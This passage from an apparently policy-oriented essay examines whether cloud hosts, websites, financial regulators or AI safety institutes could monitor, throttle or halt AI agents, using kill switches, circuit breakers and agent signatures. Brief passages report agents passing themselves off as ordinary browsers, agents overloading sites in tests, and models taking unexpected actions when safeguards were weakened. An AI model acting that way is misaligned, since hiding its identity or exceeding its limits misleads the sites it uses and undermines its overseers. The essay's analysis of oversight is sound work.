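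A host may also police itself poorly. Google builds models and runs them in its own data centers, while Microsoft and Amazon have close financial ties to the AI companies they host. Heim and colleagues thought such partners had an unusually strong incentive to collude on false reports. They suggested outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers and perhaps licenses for hosts.

### What has become law

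In January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. The rule would also require them to report foreign customers' transactions that could result in the training of large AI models, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024). *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA policy database based on a copy from March 2025, still listed the rule as a proposal.

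Export controls on chips have since imposed binding duties. In January 2026 the bureau began reviewing some sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the conditions include customer checks and safeguards on remote access.

A broader rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), anyone supplying advanced chips needs a license if they know the chips will go to a data center that provides significant computing power to companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Data centers must investigate who owns and controls their customers. Those that already served such companies have 90 days to get a license, and commercial recommendation systems are exempt. Before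 the rule, a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could often rent one in a third country, because the bureau had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) calls the change a material narrowing of that exemption.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026). A chip's total in these units is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or about 15,800 units, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. Data centers that work as one network count together, so an operator can't escape the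 rule just by spreading the work over linked sites. A later change of customers also counts.

The rule shows that a government can make hosts, including those abroad, find out who is behind an account. But a host can meet all of the rule's requirements without knowing anything about agents. 760 H100s running at a quarter of their top speed perform roughly the 2 × 10¹⁷ operations a second of the earlier example, so a data center could run some 20,000 agents for a Chinese company and stay below the threshold. Companies based in most other countries face no limit under this control.

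### The hospital on the same account

Suppose a software company rents 400 servers on a single account. Forty of them run booking agents for stranded passengers, and the other 360 schedule operations and nursing shifts for a group of hospitals. The booking site is failing, and its operator asks the host for help.

The host can suspend the account, but that stops both the booking agents and the hospitals' schedules. It could instead cut the company's capacity by a tenth, but without knowing which servers do what, it would on average switch off 36 hospital servers and four that run booking agents. If both services also use the same model on the same rented accelerators, the chips may process a passenger's request and a nurse's in the same batch, and no hardware switch can stop one without the other.

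The host does control the network, so it could block or slow traffic from the account to the booking site. That would spare the hospitals, but it would also stop people from booking through the company's app. This approach only works if the host knows which site is having trouble.

With better preparation, hosts could target their other interventions more precisely. Heim and colleagues suggest that hosts collect declarations from large customers about the work they run. If the software company had put hospital scheduling on a separate account and declared it essential, the host could have cut off the right 40 servers. Hosts would have to check these declarations, or every customer would call its agents essential.

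### Fourteen hours in October 2025

An accidental outage at AWS gives some idea of what happens when a large part of one host stops working. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to a fault in the automatic system that maintains the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services rely on. One copy of the updating program fell behind and wrote an old set of addresses over a newer one. Another copy then deleted the old set in a routine cleanup, which left the database in AWS's Northern Virginia region with no address.

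From 11:48 pm Pacific time on 19 October, programs could not make new connections to the database. AWS's engineers found the cause after 50 minutes and had restored the addresses by 2:25 am. By then the system that allocates new virtual servers had lost contact with many of the physical machines it managed. It tried to re-register them all at once, but the attempts timed out and more work piled up. The engineers had no established procedure for this. They slowed incoming requests and restarted parts of the system, and the disruption ended at 2:20 pm.

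The AWS outage stopped Signal from working, disrupted Slack and Zoom, and took down thousands of websites and apps, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?*. The network-intelligence company Ookla counted more than 17 million problem reports about 3,500 organizations, according to *A single point of failure triggered the Amazon outage affecting millions*. Users of one AWS database service could not run queries with certain credentials anywhere in the world, because a defect sent their requests through Virginia. The network-monitoring company ThousandEyes analyzed both this outage, in *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025), and one on 5 December that year at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites.

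A host that suspends one account does far less damage than the outage did. The outage is a better guide to what would happen if someone ordered a whole region shut down to stop the agents in it. AWS had full access to its own systems and still had not foreseen how far the failures from one missing address would spread.

The recovery also showed that hosts can limit some work while letting other work continue. When servers ran short, AWS slowed background jobs on Lambda, its service for running short programs on demand, so that requests needing an immediate answer went first. It could do this without knowing what the programs were for. Virtual servers already running stayed up while launches of new ones failed. A host could deliberately do something similar to agents by refusing a customer extra servers, which would stop a surge from growing without interrupting existing work. It would need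 to lift the limit gradually, as AWS did, or the waiting work would arrive all at once.

### How far a host's reach extends

Hosts have several strengths as candidates for the balancing role. Only a few companies rent out computing on a large scale, and they already know a good deal about their customers. If a victim knows only the internet address of an attacking machine, the host can look up who rented it, although a criminal may have signed up with a false name and a stolen card. The host can then stop the machine without the deployer's cooperation, even if it runs an open-weight model that nobody else can control.

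Somebody else has to give a host a reason to act, because the host has little idea that 10,000 agents want the same train, and its contracts don't require it to care. I would therefore trust hosts more to carry out a well-targeted order, and to keep the records needed to target it, than to decide when agents should slow down.

A deployer who loses an account can also move. Agent programs are easy to copy, so the deployer may have the agent running again on another host, or in another country, within the hour. Heim and colleagues suggest that the United States and its allies could sell advanced chips only to countries that supervise their hosts, though they acknowledge this might hurt the American chip industry. Such a restriction would affect where large models run, but it would do little about the agent programs that call them, because those programs don't need advanced chips.

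Agents that use small models are even harder to see or stop, because they can run on a company's own computers or a hobbyist's desktop, without a cloud host. These agents still have to send their orders and bookings to other people's websites, and the owners of those sites can refuse them.

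## Can the platforms on which agents act hold them back?

A booking site can turn away an agent regardless of the model or machine it runs on, so platforms can stop agents that neither model providers nor compute hosts can control. But platforms often can't tell that a visitor is an agent, and each one sees only what happens on its own service.

Several companies may handle a single booking by an agent. A content-delivery network (CDN), such as Cloudflare or Akamai, carries and filters traffic for many websites, so it may be the first to receive the agent's request. The booking site checks for seats and takes the order. A card network such as Visa then passes the payment request to the passenger's bank. An app store may have distributed the travel app that runs the agent. The store can remove the app, but copies already on people's phones usually keep working, so removing it is no use in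 an emergency.

### Telling agents from people

Websites have long tried to spot automated visitors by checking their internet address, how fast they click, and their user-agent string, a line of text in which a browser identifies itself. But any program can send Chrome's string. An agent that runs in a user's own browser also has the user's home address and account, so it looks like a person by most of these measures.

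Web Bot Auth, which engineers at Cloudflare proposed in 2025, replaces the clues with a cryptographic signature:

1. The company that runs the agent creates a pair of matching keys. It keeps one secret and publishes the other on its website.
2. The agent uses the secret key to sign each request. The signature covers the name of the site it is visiting and an expiry time, so a thief can't reuse it elsewhere or much later.
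3. The site fetches the published key and checks the signature. If they match, the request came from someone who holds that company's secret key.

OpenAI began signing the requests of its ChatGPT agent that year. A signature identifies the company behind an agent but not the user, and it does not guarantee good behavior. Visitors whose requests are unsigned could still be people or disguised agents.

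Card networks have built on the same idea. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, uses signatures based on Web Bot Auth to show a shop that it is dealing with an approved agent. Mastercard's Agent Pay gives an agent a stand-in card number tied to that agent and to the limits its user has set. The bank can cancel that number without cancelling the card.

### Chan's proposals and their adoption

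Chan and various co-authors have proposed going further. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) suggested an identifier for each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, along with information that others could look up before dealing with it. A site could then turn away one faulty agent without turning away every agent from the same company. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) added a wider set of shared systems that would sit outside the agents, much as encryption standards support online shopping today. By late 2026, companies had adopted some of these in part:

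| Proposal | Purpose | Adoption by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Links to a legal identity | Show which person or company answers for an agent | Partial: signatures identify companies and card schemes identify cardholders, if the agent's maker takes part |
| Certification | Let others check claims about how an agent behaves | Little in common use |
| Separate channels for agents | Let a service slow agents without slowing people | Partial: some shops take orders through agreed interfaces, but other agents browse the ordinary site |
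| Incident reporting | Tell the right people about harm an agent has done | Mostly improvised, as when Anthropic contacted the Philadelphia police |
| Rollbacks | Undo an agent's actions | Card refunds, but no general system |

Companies have a reason not to identify their agents, since sites may use the information to block them. The Information reports that many websites treated OpenAI's and Google's browser agents as bots and blocked them. PYMNTS's *Perplexity’s Agents Crash Amazon’s Gate and Spark a Legal Showdown* quotes the opposite complaint, that merchants have no good way to know who is behind an agent. Companies will probably adopt signatures widely only if sites treat signed agents better than unsigned ones.

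### Slowing agents down

Like a model provider, a site can set a rate limit for each account or internet address. This stops one program that makes too many requests but not thousands of agents that make a few each, so the site also needs a limit on total requests.

A booking site can hold agents back by putting visitors in a virtual queue, as ticket sellers do for popular concerts, and admitting only as many as it can serve. If it can complete 600 bookings a minute, it can deal with 10,000 agents in about 17 minutes. Assigning places at random removes the advantage of arriving a fraction of a second earlier, much as a random delay in car chargers spreads out their start times. The site also has to limit each account or card to one place, or agents will join the queue many times. A queue keeps the site running but doesn't increase the number of train seats available.

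Spending caps protect an agent's own user. A bank can decline a payment above the user's limit, which would stop a faulty agent from buying 40 tickets but not 10,000 agents from buying one each.

Programs that nobody intended as an attack can cause the worst overloads. In January 2025, TechCrunch reported that OpenAI's crawler, a program that collects web pages, had knocked out the site of Triplegangers, a seven-person company that sells 3D scans of people. The crawler was trying to download pictures and descriptions of some 65,000 products, and its requests came from about 600 internet addresses. With a limit of 60 requests a minute for each address, it could still have sent 36,000 a minute. The company eventually dealt with the crawler with Cloudflare's filters and a file listing the pages crawlers should not visit. Agents can do similar damage, as OpenAI's did to a software store during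 the July 2026 test.

### How much traffic comes from agents?

Nobody knows exactly how much internet traffic comes from bots, partly because disguised agents are counted as people. Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* (2026) reports that non-human traffic has exceeded half of the internet's total for the first time. IBM's *The web's top user?* cites Cloudflare's live tracker, which attributes 57.6% of requests to bots and 42.4% to people, but it also reports doubts about what those numbers mean. When bots overtook people depends on the measure. PPC Land reported Cloudflare figures for 2025 in which people made only 43.5% of requests for web pages, so bots were already ahead on that measure.

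Most bots are not agents. Cloudflare found that 52% of crawler requests in June 2026 were for AI training, up from 22% in spring 2025. The security firm HUMAN Security analyzed traffic from about 1,200 customers and attributed only about 1.7% of AI-driven traffic in 2025 to agents that carry out tasks in a browser, according to *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026).

HUMAN Security also found that traffic from agents that take actions had grown by 7,851% in a year, Fortune (2026) reported. That is about an 80-fold increase, from roughly 0.02% of 2025's total AI-driven traffic to 1.7% of it. Akamai found that agent traffic fell in nearly every industry after the Cyber Week sales of late 2025, while AI bot traffic as a whole rose. The two companies have different customers and may count agents differently, so both could be right about their own networks. A balancing authority would not have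 an agreed figure for how many agents there are.

### Amazon against Perplexity

The best test so far of a platform's right to exclude agents concerns Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity. Comet includes an optional assistant that can shop for the user. The assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to click.

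Before Perplexity released Comet, Amazon told the company that its AI products could not use the Amazon store. In October 2025, Amazon's lawyer accused Perplexity of entering the store covertly and told it to stop (Kaba, 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*). Amazon sued in November, and its complaint, quoted by Educated Guesswork, alleged that Comet's agent passed itself off as Google Chrome. According to the law firm Jones Day (2026), Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to suppress a competing product that undermined Amazon's advertising and upselling.

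Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US law that forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorization. In March 2026, a district judge found the case close but granted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity. An appeals court put the injunction on hold and then threw it out on 4 August.

Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, wrote for the three-judge panel that it is the user who accesses Amazon's computers, that the assistant is a tool, and that Perplexity does not enter Amazon's servers merely by receiving screenshots and sending instructions. The panel also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary shoppers criminals for helping Perplexity get in. It thought Amazon's evidence of harm was weak, since much of it concerned the possibility that the assistant would choose a worse price or delivery option.

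Smith limited the ruling to this law and these facts, and a company that controls its agent more tightly might get a different result. According to a footnote, Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service with users. On 10 September the appeals court rejected another attempt by Amazon to stop Perplexity and left the August decision in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

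Amazon then turned to contract law. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity on 21 September. The evening before, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, after Meta declined a request to leave Amazon out of the product. Muse's users saw a popup message about unauthorized agents. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself while browsing and appeared to capture customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse could use stored passwords without seeing them.

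Amazon lost its injunction because it asked a court to use hacking law against another company. The ruling did not require Amazon to let agents in, and Amazon blocked Muse within days of the launch without waiting for a court order. A platform that can recognize an agent can usually exclude it, at least until the maker changes the agent. In the Comet case, Amazon and Perplexity disagree about whether Perplexity altered the assistant's user-agent string after Amazon first blocked it.

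### A referee with a team in the game

Amazon also has a commercial interest in keeping other companies' agents out, because an agent that goes straight to a product gives its user less reason to look at sponsored listings. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) puts Amazon's advertising revenue at $68 billion in the previous year. Amazon is working to block Google's and OpenAI's agents as well as Meta's.

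Amazon also runs its own shopping agent, Buy for Me, which makes purchases on other companies' sites. Bloomberg's *Amazon AI Tool Offers Merchants’ Products Without Their Consent* (2026) reports that Sarah Burzio, who owns a stationery business and does not sell on Amazon, noticed orders from strange email addresses around Christmas 2025 and found that Amazon had copied her product listings. She didn't mind the extra customers until people started complaining. Amazon says that retailers can opt out and that the experiment helps them reach new customers. But when Meta's agent came to Amazon's store, Amazon argued that shopping agents should operate openly and respect a seller's decision about whether to take part.

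Amazon's concerns about passwords and undisclosed agents may still be justified. But a platform could block an agent to protect customers, to protect its advertising or to favor its own agent, and outsiders would have trouble telling which. If platforms are to hold agents back on the public's behalf, somebody will have to check that they apply the same limits to their own agents.

### Fifty sites and no alarm

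Even a platform with no such conflict sees only its own visitors. Suppose the stranded passengers' agents spread their searches over 50 booking sites that all sell seats on the same trains. Each site receives 200 extra requests a minute, but its alarm is set at 500 extra, so nobody notices. Every site checks for seats with the railway's single reservation system, which now receives 50 × 200 = 10,000 extra requests a minute. If it can handle only 6,000, it slows down for everyone, including the staff at station ticket offices.

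The sites could set their alarms lower, but they would get more false alarms. If each site's traffic normally has a standard deviation of 150 requests a minute, an alarm set at 500 above average would go off by chance once every day or two, while one set at 200 above average would go off about every 11 minutes.

Adding up the figures from all the sites works much better, because chance variations partly cancel out. If the sites vary independently, their total has a standard deviation of 150 × √50, or about 1,060. The extra 10,000 requests are more than nine times that, while the extra requests at any single site are only 1.3 times that site's standard deviation. Real sites get busy together on holiday weekends, so the advantage would be smaller in practice.

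A CDN that served 20 of the sites would already have much of this advantage, because it would see 4,000 extra requests against a standard deviation of about 670. But the CDN works for each site separately, and none of its customers has a problem to report. A card network might see purchases at all 50 sites, but only once the agents start paying.

Blocking can also push agents elsewhere. If one site blocks them, its 200 requests a minute spread over the other 49, adding about four to each. If 30 sites do so, the remaining 20 receive 500 each and reach their alarm thresholds at about the same time. If they then block agents too, all 10,000 requests move to the railway's own site. The reservation system still gets 10,000 extra requests a minute until the last site blocks the agents. The generators that disconnected in Spain in 2025 similarly made matters worse for those still connected.

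### What a local limit can do

The railway could prevent the overload by itself. Its reservation system can handle 6,000 extra requests a minute, so it could allow each site 120 and make the rest wait. It does not need to know which requests come from agents, what models they use or why they are all searching at once. Computers on the internet already send data more slowly when the network is congested, without instructions from a central body. Such limits are inexpensive and do not require anyone to give up privacy.

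Platform controls work where one owner can measure the strain and limit it. Suppose instead that each of the 10,000 agents reserves three refundable rooms, each at a different hotel, in case there is no train. The agents then hold 30,000 rooms for 10,000 people. Each hotel sees only strong bookings and no website slows down, but a traveler who arrives without an agent may find the whole city full. At least 20,000 of the 30,000 rooms will come free late in the evening or stay empty.

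A deposit would discourage agents from holding rooms they don't need, but a hotel that introduces one alone may lose bookings to other hotels, so the hotels would have to act together. Stock exchanges already act together when prices fall too far, because public regulators have approved rules under which they all halt trading at the same time.

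## Do financial market regulators already have the needed powers?

Financial regulators come closer than any other candidate to having a balancing authority's powers. They have dealt with automated traders for decades, and their rules cover everything from a single mistaken order to a market-wide crash. But these powers apply only to orders on regulated markets, so they do not cover an agent that continues operating elsewhere or the company whose model it uses.

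### From one order to the whole market

Investors normally have to send orders to US stock exchanges through a broker. Since 2011, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the country's stock markets, has required brokers to check each order automatically before it reaches the exchange. The broker's software must reject an order that would take the customer past a credit limit, or whose price or size looks like a mistake.

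How well these checks work depends on their settings. In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The rest went to an algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares in small pieces before the trader cancelled the order. British regulators fined the bank £61.6 million.

If a bad order gets through, the firm that sent it needs a kill switch. European rules require firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders on every exchange at once. Knight Capital, an American broker, needed one on 1 August 2012, when faulty software sent millions of unintended orders in 45 minutes and cost it more than $460 million. Knight had no procedure for such an emergency, and its staff made things worse by guessing at the cause and removing new code from the seven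 servers where it was working properly.

Price bands apply even if a firm doesn't notice its own mistake. For a large American company's shares, US exchanges reject trades more than 5% above or below the average price of the previous five minutes. If that average is $100, nobody can trade below $95 or above $105. If some shares offered at $95 are still unsold after 15 seconds, trading in the share stops everywhere for five minutes. Most smaller companies have bands of 10%, and some bands widen near the end of the day.

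Circuit breakers halt the whole market. They depend on how far the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has fallen since the previous day's close:

| Fall in the S&P 500 | Before 3:25 pm | From 3:25 pm |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 13% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 20% | Trading ends for the day | Trading ends for the day |

If the index closed at 7,500 yesterday, the thresholds today are 6,975, 6,525 and 6,000. The triggers are public and automatic, so an exchange has little room to favor anyone. The SEC can also suspend all trading on an exchange for up to 90 days if it notifies the president and the president does not object.

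Finally, brokers and exchanges report the history of every order to a shared database, the Consolidated Audit Trail, so that regulators can reconstruct what happened. These reports are due the next morning, whereas a grid control room gets its figures every six seconds.

### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

Most of these rules date from the Flash Crash. According to a joint report by staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US futures regulator, investors were already nervous about Greek debt that day. At 2:32 pm, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

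High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and then began trading them back and forth among themselves. This raised the volume without bringing in new buyers, so the program sold faster. If 50,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would try to sell 4,500 in the next. If this trading doubled the volume, it would try to sell 9,000.

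In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. At 2:45:28, the futures exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. Prices steadied and then began to recover.

By then, the trouble had spread to individual shares. Many trading firms' systems had detected abnormal prices and stopped trading, as designed, but this removed most of the remaining buyers. The only quotes left for some orders were placeholders, which firms had posted at absurd prices such as one cent because they did not expect them to be used. Between 2:40 and 3:00 pm, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% above or below earlier levels. Exchanges later cancelled those trades.

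The firms' own safety switches made the shortage of buyers worse, much as the protective relays in Spain worsened the voltage problem in 2025. Putting a kill switch in every agent could have the same effect if all the switches had the same trigger.

The market-wide circuit breaker did not trigger because its lowest threshold was then a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, which fell about 9%. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares under its own rules, but other exchanges kept trading them.

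Regulators responded within weeks by introducing coordinated pauses in the trading of individual shares. The price bands replaced these pauses from 2013. Regulators also banned the placeholder quotes, introduced the broker checks and lowered the first threshold for a market-wide halt to a 7% fall. The S&P 500 had fallen about 8.6% at its lowest, so today's rule would have halted the market.

The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission took 147 days to publish their joint report on the flash crash of May 6, 2010, even though they had legal access to the records. In 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with manipulating the futures market that day by placing orders he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty the next year, but experts still disagree about how much he contributed to the crash. The SEC ordered the creation of a consolidated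 audit trail of orders and trades in 2012, but the system began collecting data on stock orders only in 2020.

### Do halts calm a market or start a rush?

A trading halt gives people time to check the news and raise money to buy. But the prospect of a halt also gives them a reason to sell early, because anyone who waits may be unable to sell. Economists call this the magnet effect, since prices seem to be drawn toward the threshold that triggers the halt. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, by Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, presents a mathematical model in which a circuit breaker lowers prices, increases volatility and makes a fall to the threshold more likely.

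China's experience in January 2016 fits that model. Its new circuit breaker stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January, shares reached the first threshold about 12 minutes after the market opened, and the second within a minute or two of trading resuming. Regulators suspended the system that night, after four days of trading. The gap between the two thresholds was probably too small, because anyone still holding shares after the first halt had a strong reason to sell before the second.

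The American evidence is more favorable. The S&P 500 fell 7%, the threshold for halting trading, on four days in March 2020, but never reached the next threshold of 13%. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm, though the exchanges were judging their own rules. The halts may have slowed the falls, but on three of the four days the index closed below the level at which trading had stopped.

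Pausing trading in individual shares can also cause problems in other parts of the market. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. With so many shares paused, traders struggled to value the funds that held them.

AI agents could make a rush to sell before a trading halt more likely. An agent can read the public threshold for a halt, calculate how close the market is to it and sell before a person could react. Agents on the same model may all do so at the same moment. But a deployer could tell its agents never to sell merely because a halt is near, and agents would probably follow that instruction more reliably than frightened people would.

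### What the authorities were considering in 2026

AI agents do not yet do much of the trading. In *Agents of change*, a speech on 30 June 2026, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. She worried that agents might respond in the same way to the same trigger and make a sell-off worse, and she asked whether the system could "observe and contain" their behavior.

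In her speech, Breeden raised the possibility of a guardrail, similar to a circuit breaker or kill switch, that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She presented it as a question for research and proposed no threshold, although Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* makes the idea sound fairly advanced. She also acknowledged that existing rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that a person could not realistically approve everything an agent does.

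A guardrail could stop all trading, as circuit breakers do now, or only trading by AI agents. Stopping only the agents could leave a market short of buyers. Suppose traders have offered to buy 10,000 shares, and agents made the offers for 6,000 of them. If the exchange removes the agents' offers, a person who wants to sell 5,000 shares can find buyers for only 4,000. The exchange would also need to know which offers came from agents.

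The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole UK financial system, grew more concerned about AI over the year. In April, it thought firms had not yet deployed agentic AI in ways that posed a systemic risk, according to Bruce (2026), in *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*. At its September meeting, it discussed incidents in which increasingly autonomous models had taken unexpected actions during tests with weakened safeguards, according to Financial News' *What did the Bank of England say about UK financial stability risks?* (2026).

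By 26 November, the committee was also concerned about how agents behave together. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) says recent incidents show how hard it is to control both individual agents and "multi-agent dynamics". It also says financial firms are becoming more closely connected because they rely on the same technologies and providers. The committee already watches for correlated behavior among people. It noted that hedge funds in many government bond markets were borrowing heavily to follow similar strategies, and that some of them helped push up French borrowing costs by cutting back.

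The Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, published an essay on frontier AI on 30 September. *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026) describes it in stronger terms than the passages other journalists quoted. *‘Not everybody always wins’* (Dina, 2026) reports that Bailey wrote that society should "unequivocally" keep the ability to intervene, but that regulation was not the right place to start. He wanted to start with rigorous testing before and after a model's release, to ensure that intervention would be "both possible and effective" (Ingham, 2026, *Bailey says frontier AI risks are real and increasingly significant*). These passages support having a way to stop AI systems, but leave open who would operate it and when.

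Bailey also chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from major economies. In August, he told the G20 governments that frontier AI risks "will not respect national borders" (Fitzgerald, 2026, *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*). The FSB had consulted in June on 12 sound practices for financial firms that use AI. These cover areas including board oversight, human oversight and the particular difficulties of agentic AI (XBRL International, 2026, *FSB consults on responsible AI adoption in finance*). The FSB asked for comments by 22 July, including on whether the practices were flexible enough for newer types of AI (FSB, 2026).

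Simmonds reports in *FSB consults on responsible AI adoption* that the Financial Stability Board (FSB) planned to publish the final version of its practices in October. The FSB cannot make binding rules. Its practices concern how each firm manages its own AI, but agents that are each well managed can still all sell at once.

### Testing a market of agents

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, has begun a research project on that problem with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. *Project Logos* (2026), announced on 4 June, will put language-model agents in charge of investment portfolios in a simulated market.

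The researchers will give the same investment decisions to language-model agents and to simpler programs that follow fixed rules, and compare how the two allocate money. They want to learn what makes agents act alike, whether stress makes them do so more, and which interventions change this. The BIS plans to produce a working prototype and a report. The project page lists the work as ongoing and gives no results.

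The project may be more useful for understanding slow herding than flash crashes, because it studies how portfolio managers divide their money, while the worst of the 2010 crash took minutes. Its findings will also depend on which models and instructions the researchers choose.

An earlier simulation suggests that instructions strongly affect how agents trade. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) had language models trade with each other in an artificial stock market and found that they consistently followed the strategies he gave them. This makes an individual agent more predictable, but it also means that if thousands of investors copy the same popular prompt, their agents may well trade as a group.

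### Outside the halted exchange

A trading halt leaves traders free to act elsewhere. On 9 March 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank, and the bank expected to lose another $100 billion the next day. Nasdaq halted trading in the bank's shares on the morning of 10 March. The halt did not stop the withdrawals, which ended because regulators closed the bank.

The customers were mostly people and companies acting on the same alarming news. Suppose 2,000 companies each told an AI agent to keep their cash safe, and each agent moved $5 million to another bank. The bank would lose $10 billion in deposits, possibly within a minute. A central bank could lend it money, which is the nearest equivalent in finance to a power grid's reserves. Breeden has also raised the idea of one firm taking over another's basic functions. But no financial regulator could order the agents to slow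 down, because they belong to ordinary companies. If the agents also cancelled orders from suppliers that used the troubled bank, the problem would be entirely outside financial regulation.

Regulators would also struggle to find out what the agents had in common. Suppose 40 firms sell the same share within ten seconds, and 30 of them use agents running on the same model. The American audit trail would show orders from 40 apparently unrelated firms. European records also include a code for the algorithm that made the decision, but each firm chooses its own codes, so the 30 firms would report different codes despite using the same model.

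Regulators could require firms to record the model and version behind each order. That would be fairly simple for a firm that uses one commercial model, and harder for one that combines several or modifies an open-weight model. The records would not reveal every connection, because failures can be correlated even across different models, as outside experts pointed out in a discussion recorded in the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026). The experts, whose views are not Bank policy, also suggested setting up circuit breakers in advance.

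Most model providers are not financial firms, so financial regulators generally cannot inspect them or give them orders. In Britain, however, the Treasury can designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the financial system. Regulators can then set rules for the services it provides to financial firms and give it directions. As of April 2026, the Treasury had not designated any AI or cloud company, though it expected to make its first decisions that year. Bruce reports that Meg Hillier, who chairs Parliament's Treasury Committee, complained that the powers were "sitting unused".

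The European Union has moved faster. In November 2025, its financial regulators named 19 critical technology suppliers. The list includes the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

Even designation might not help much with correlated behavior. Both regimes mainly address whether banks can rely on their suppliers, for example during an outage or a cyberattack. A model can lead thousands of agents to sell the same share without failing in that sense. To spot the danger beforehand, somebody would have to run many copies of the model together and test how they behave. Financial regulators have little experience of testing AI models, and Breeden suggested that they draw on the work of AI security institutes.

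## Can safety institutes and AI regulators take the role?

Safety institutes have the skill that financial regulators lack, since their staff regularly test AI models from several competing companies. The European Commission can go further and fine model providers. But as of late 2026, these bodies mostly examine models, often before release. None of them runs anything like a control room to monitor deployed agents in real time, so they learn about trouble from reports that may arrive days later.

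### What the institutes do

Britain's AI Security Institute is a research body within the government's technology department. It has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing. AI companies voluntarily let it test leading models before release, but it has no legal power to demand access to a model, block a release or order anyone to stop an agent.

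The UK AISI lists monitoring among its tasks, but by this it means following the development of AI, not watching agents at work. Two posts from October 2026 in its *Updates on AISI's work* are typical of its output. In one study, researchers found that leaving certain material out of the training data of open-weight protein models works as a safeguard, though further training might undo it. In the other, they tested whether coding agents could rebuild biological AI tools from limited published information.

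The American counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until the federal government replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", a change Terrill (2026) covers in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants CAISSI to grow, put the center's operating budget at $15 million, a fraction of the British institute's.

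The center also depends on voluntary agreements. It signed them with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had signed in 2024 and have since renegotiated their terms. The new agreements cover assessments before and after release, according to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*. Post-release assessment sounds closer to a balancing role, but testing a released model is still different from monitoring its users' agents in real time.

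Congress has not written the center's responsibilities into law (Transformer, *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*), so more money alone might not give it authority. The center may not even control its own publications. In June 2026, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) released a letter to two White House officials about reports that the center had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models.

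The center's mandate could also make other countries wary of it. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" among its tasks. A European hospital or railway might reasonably doubt that the center would slow an American company's agents on its behalf.

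### What a test before release can predict

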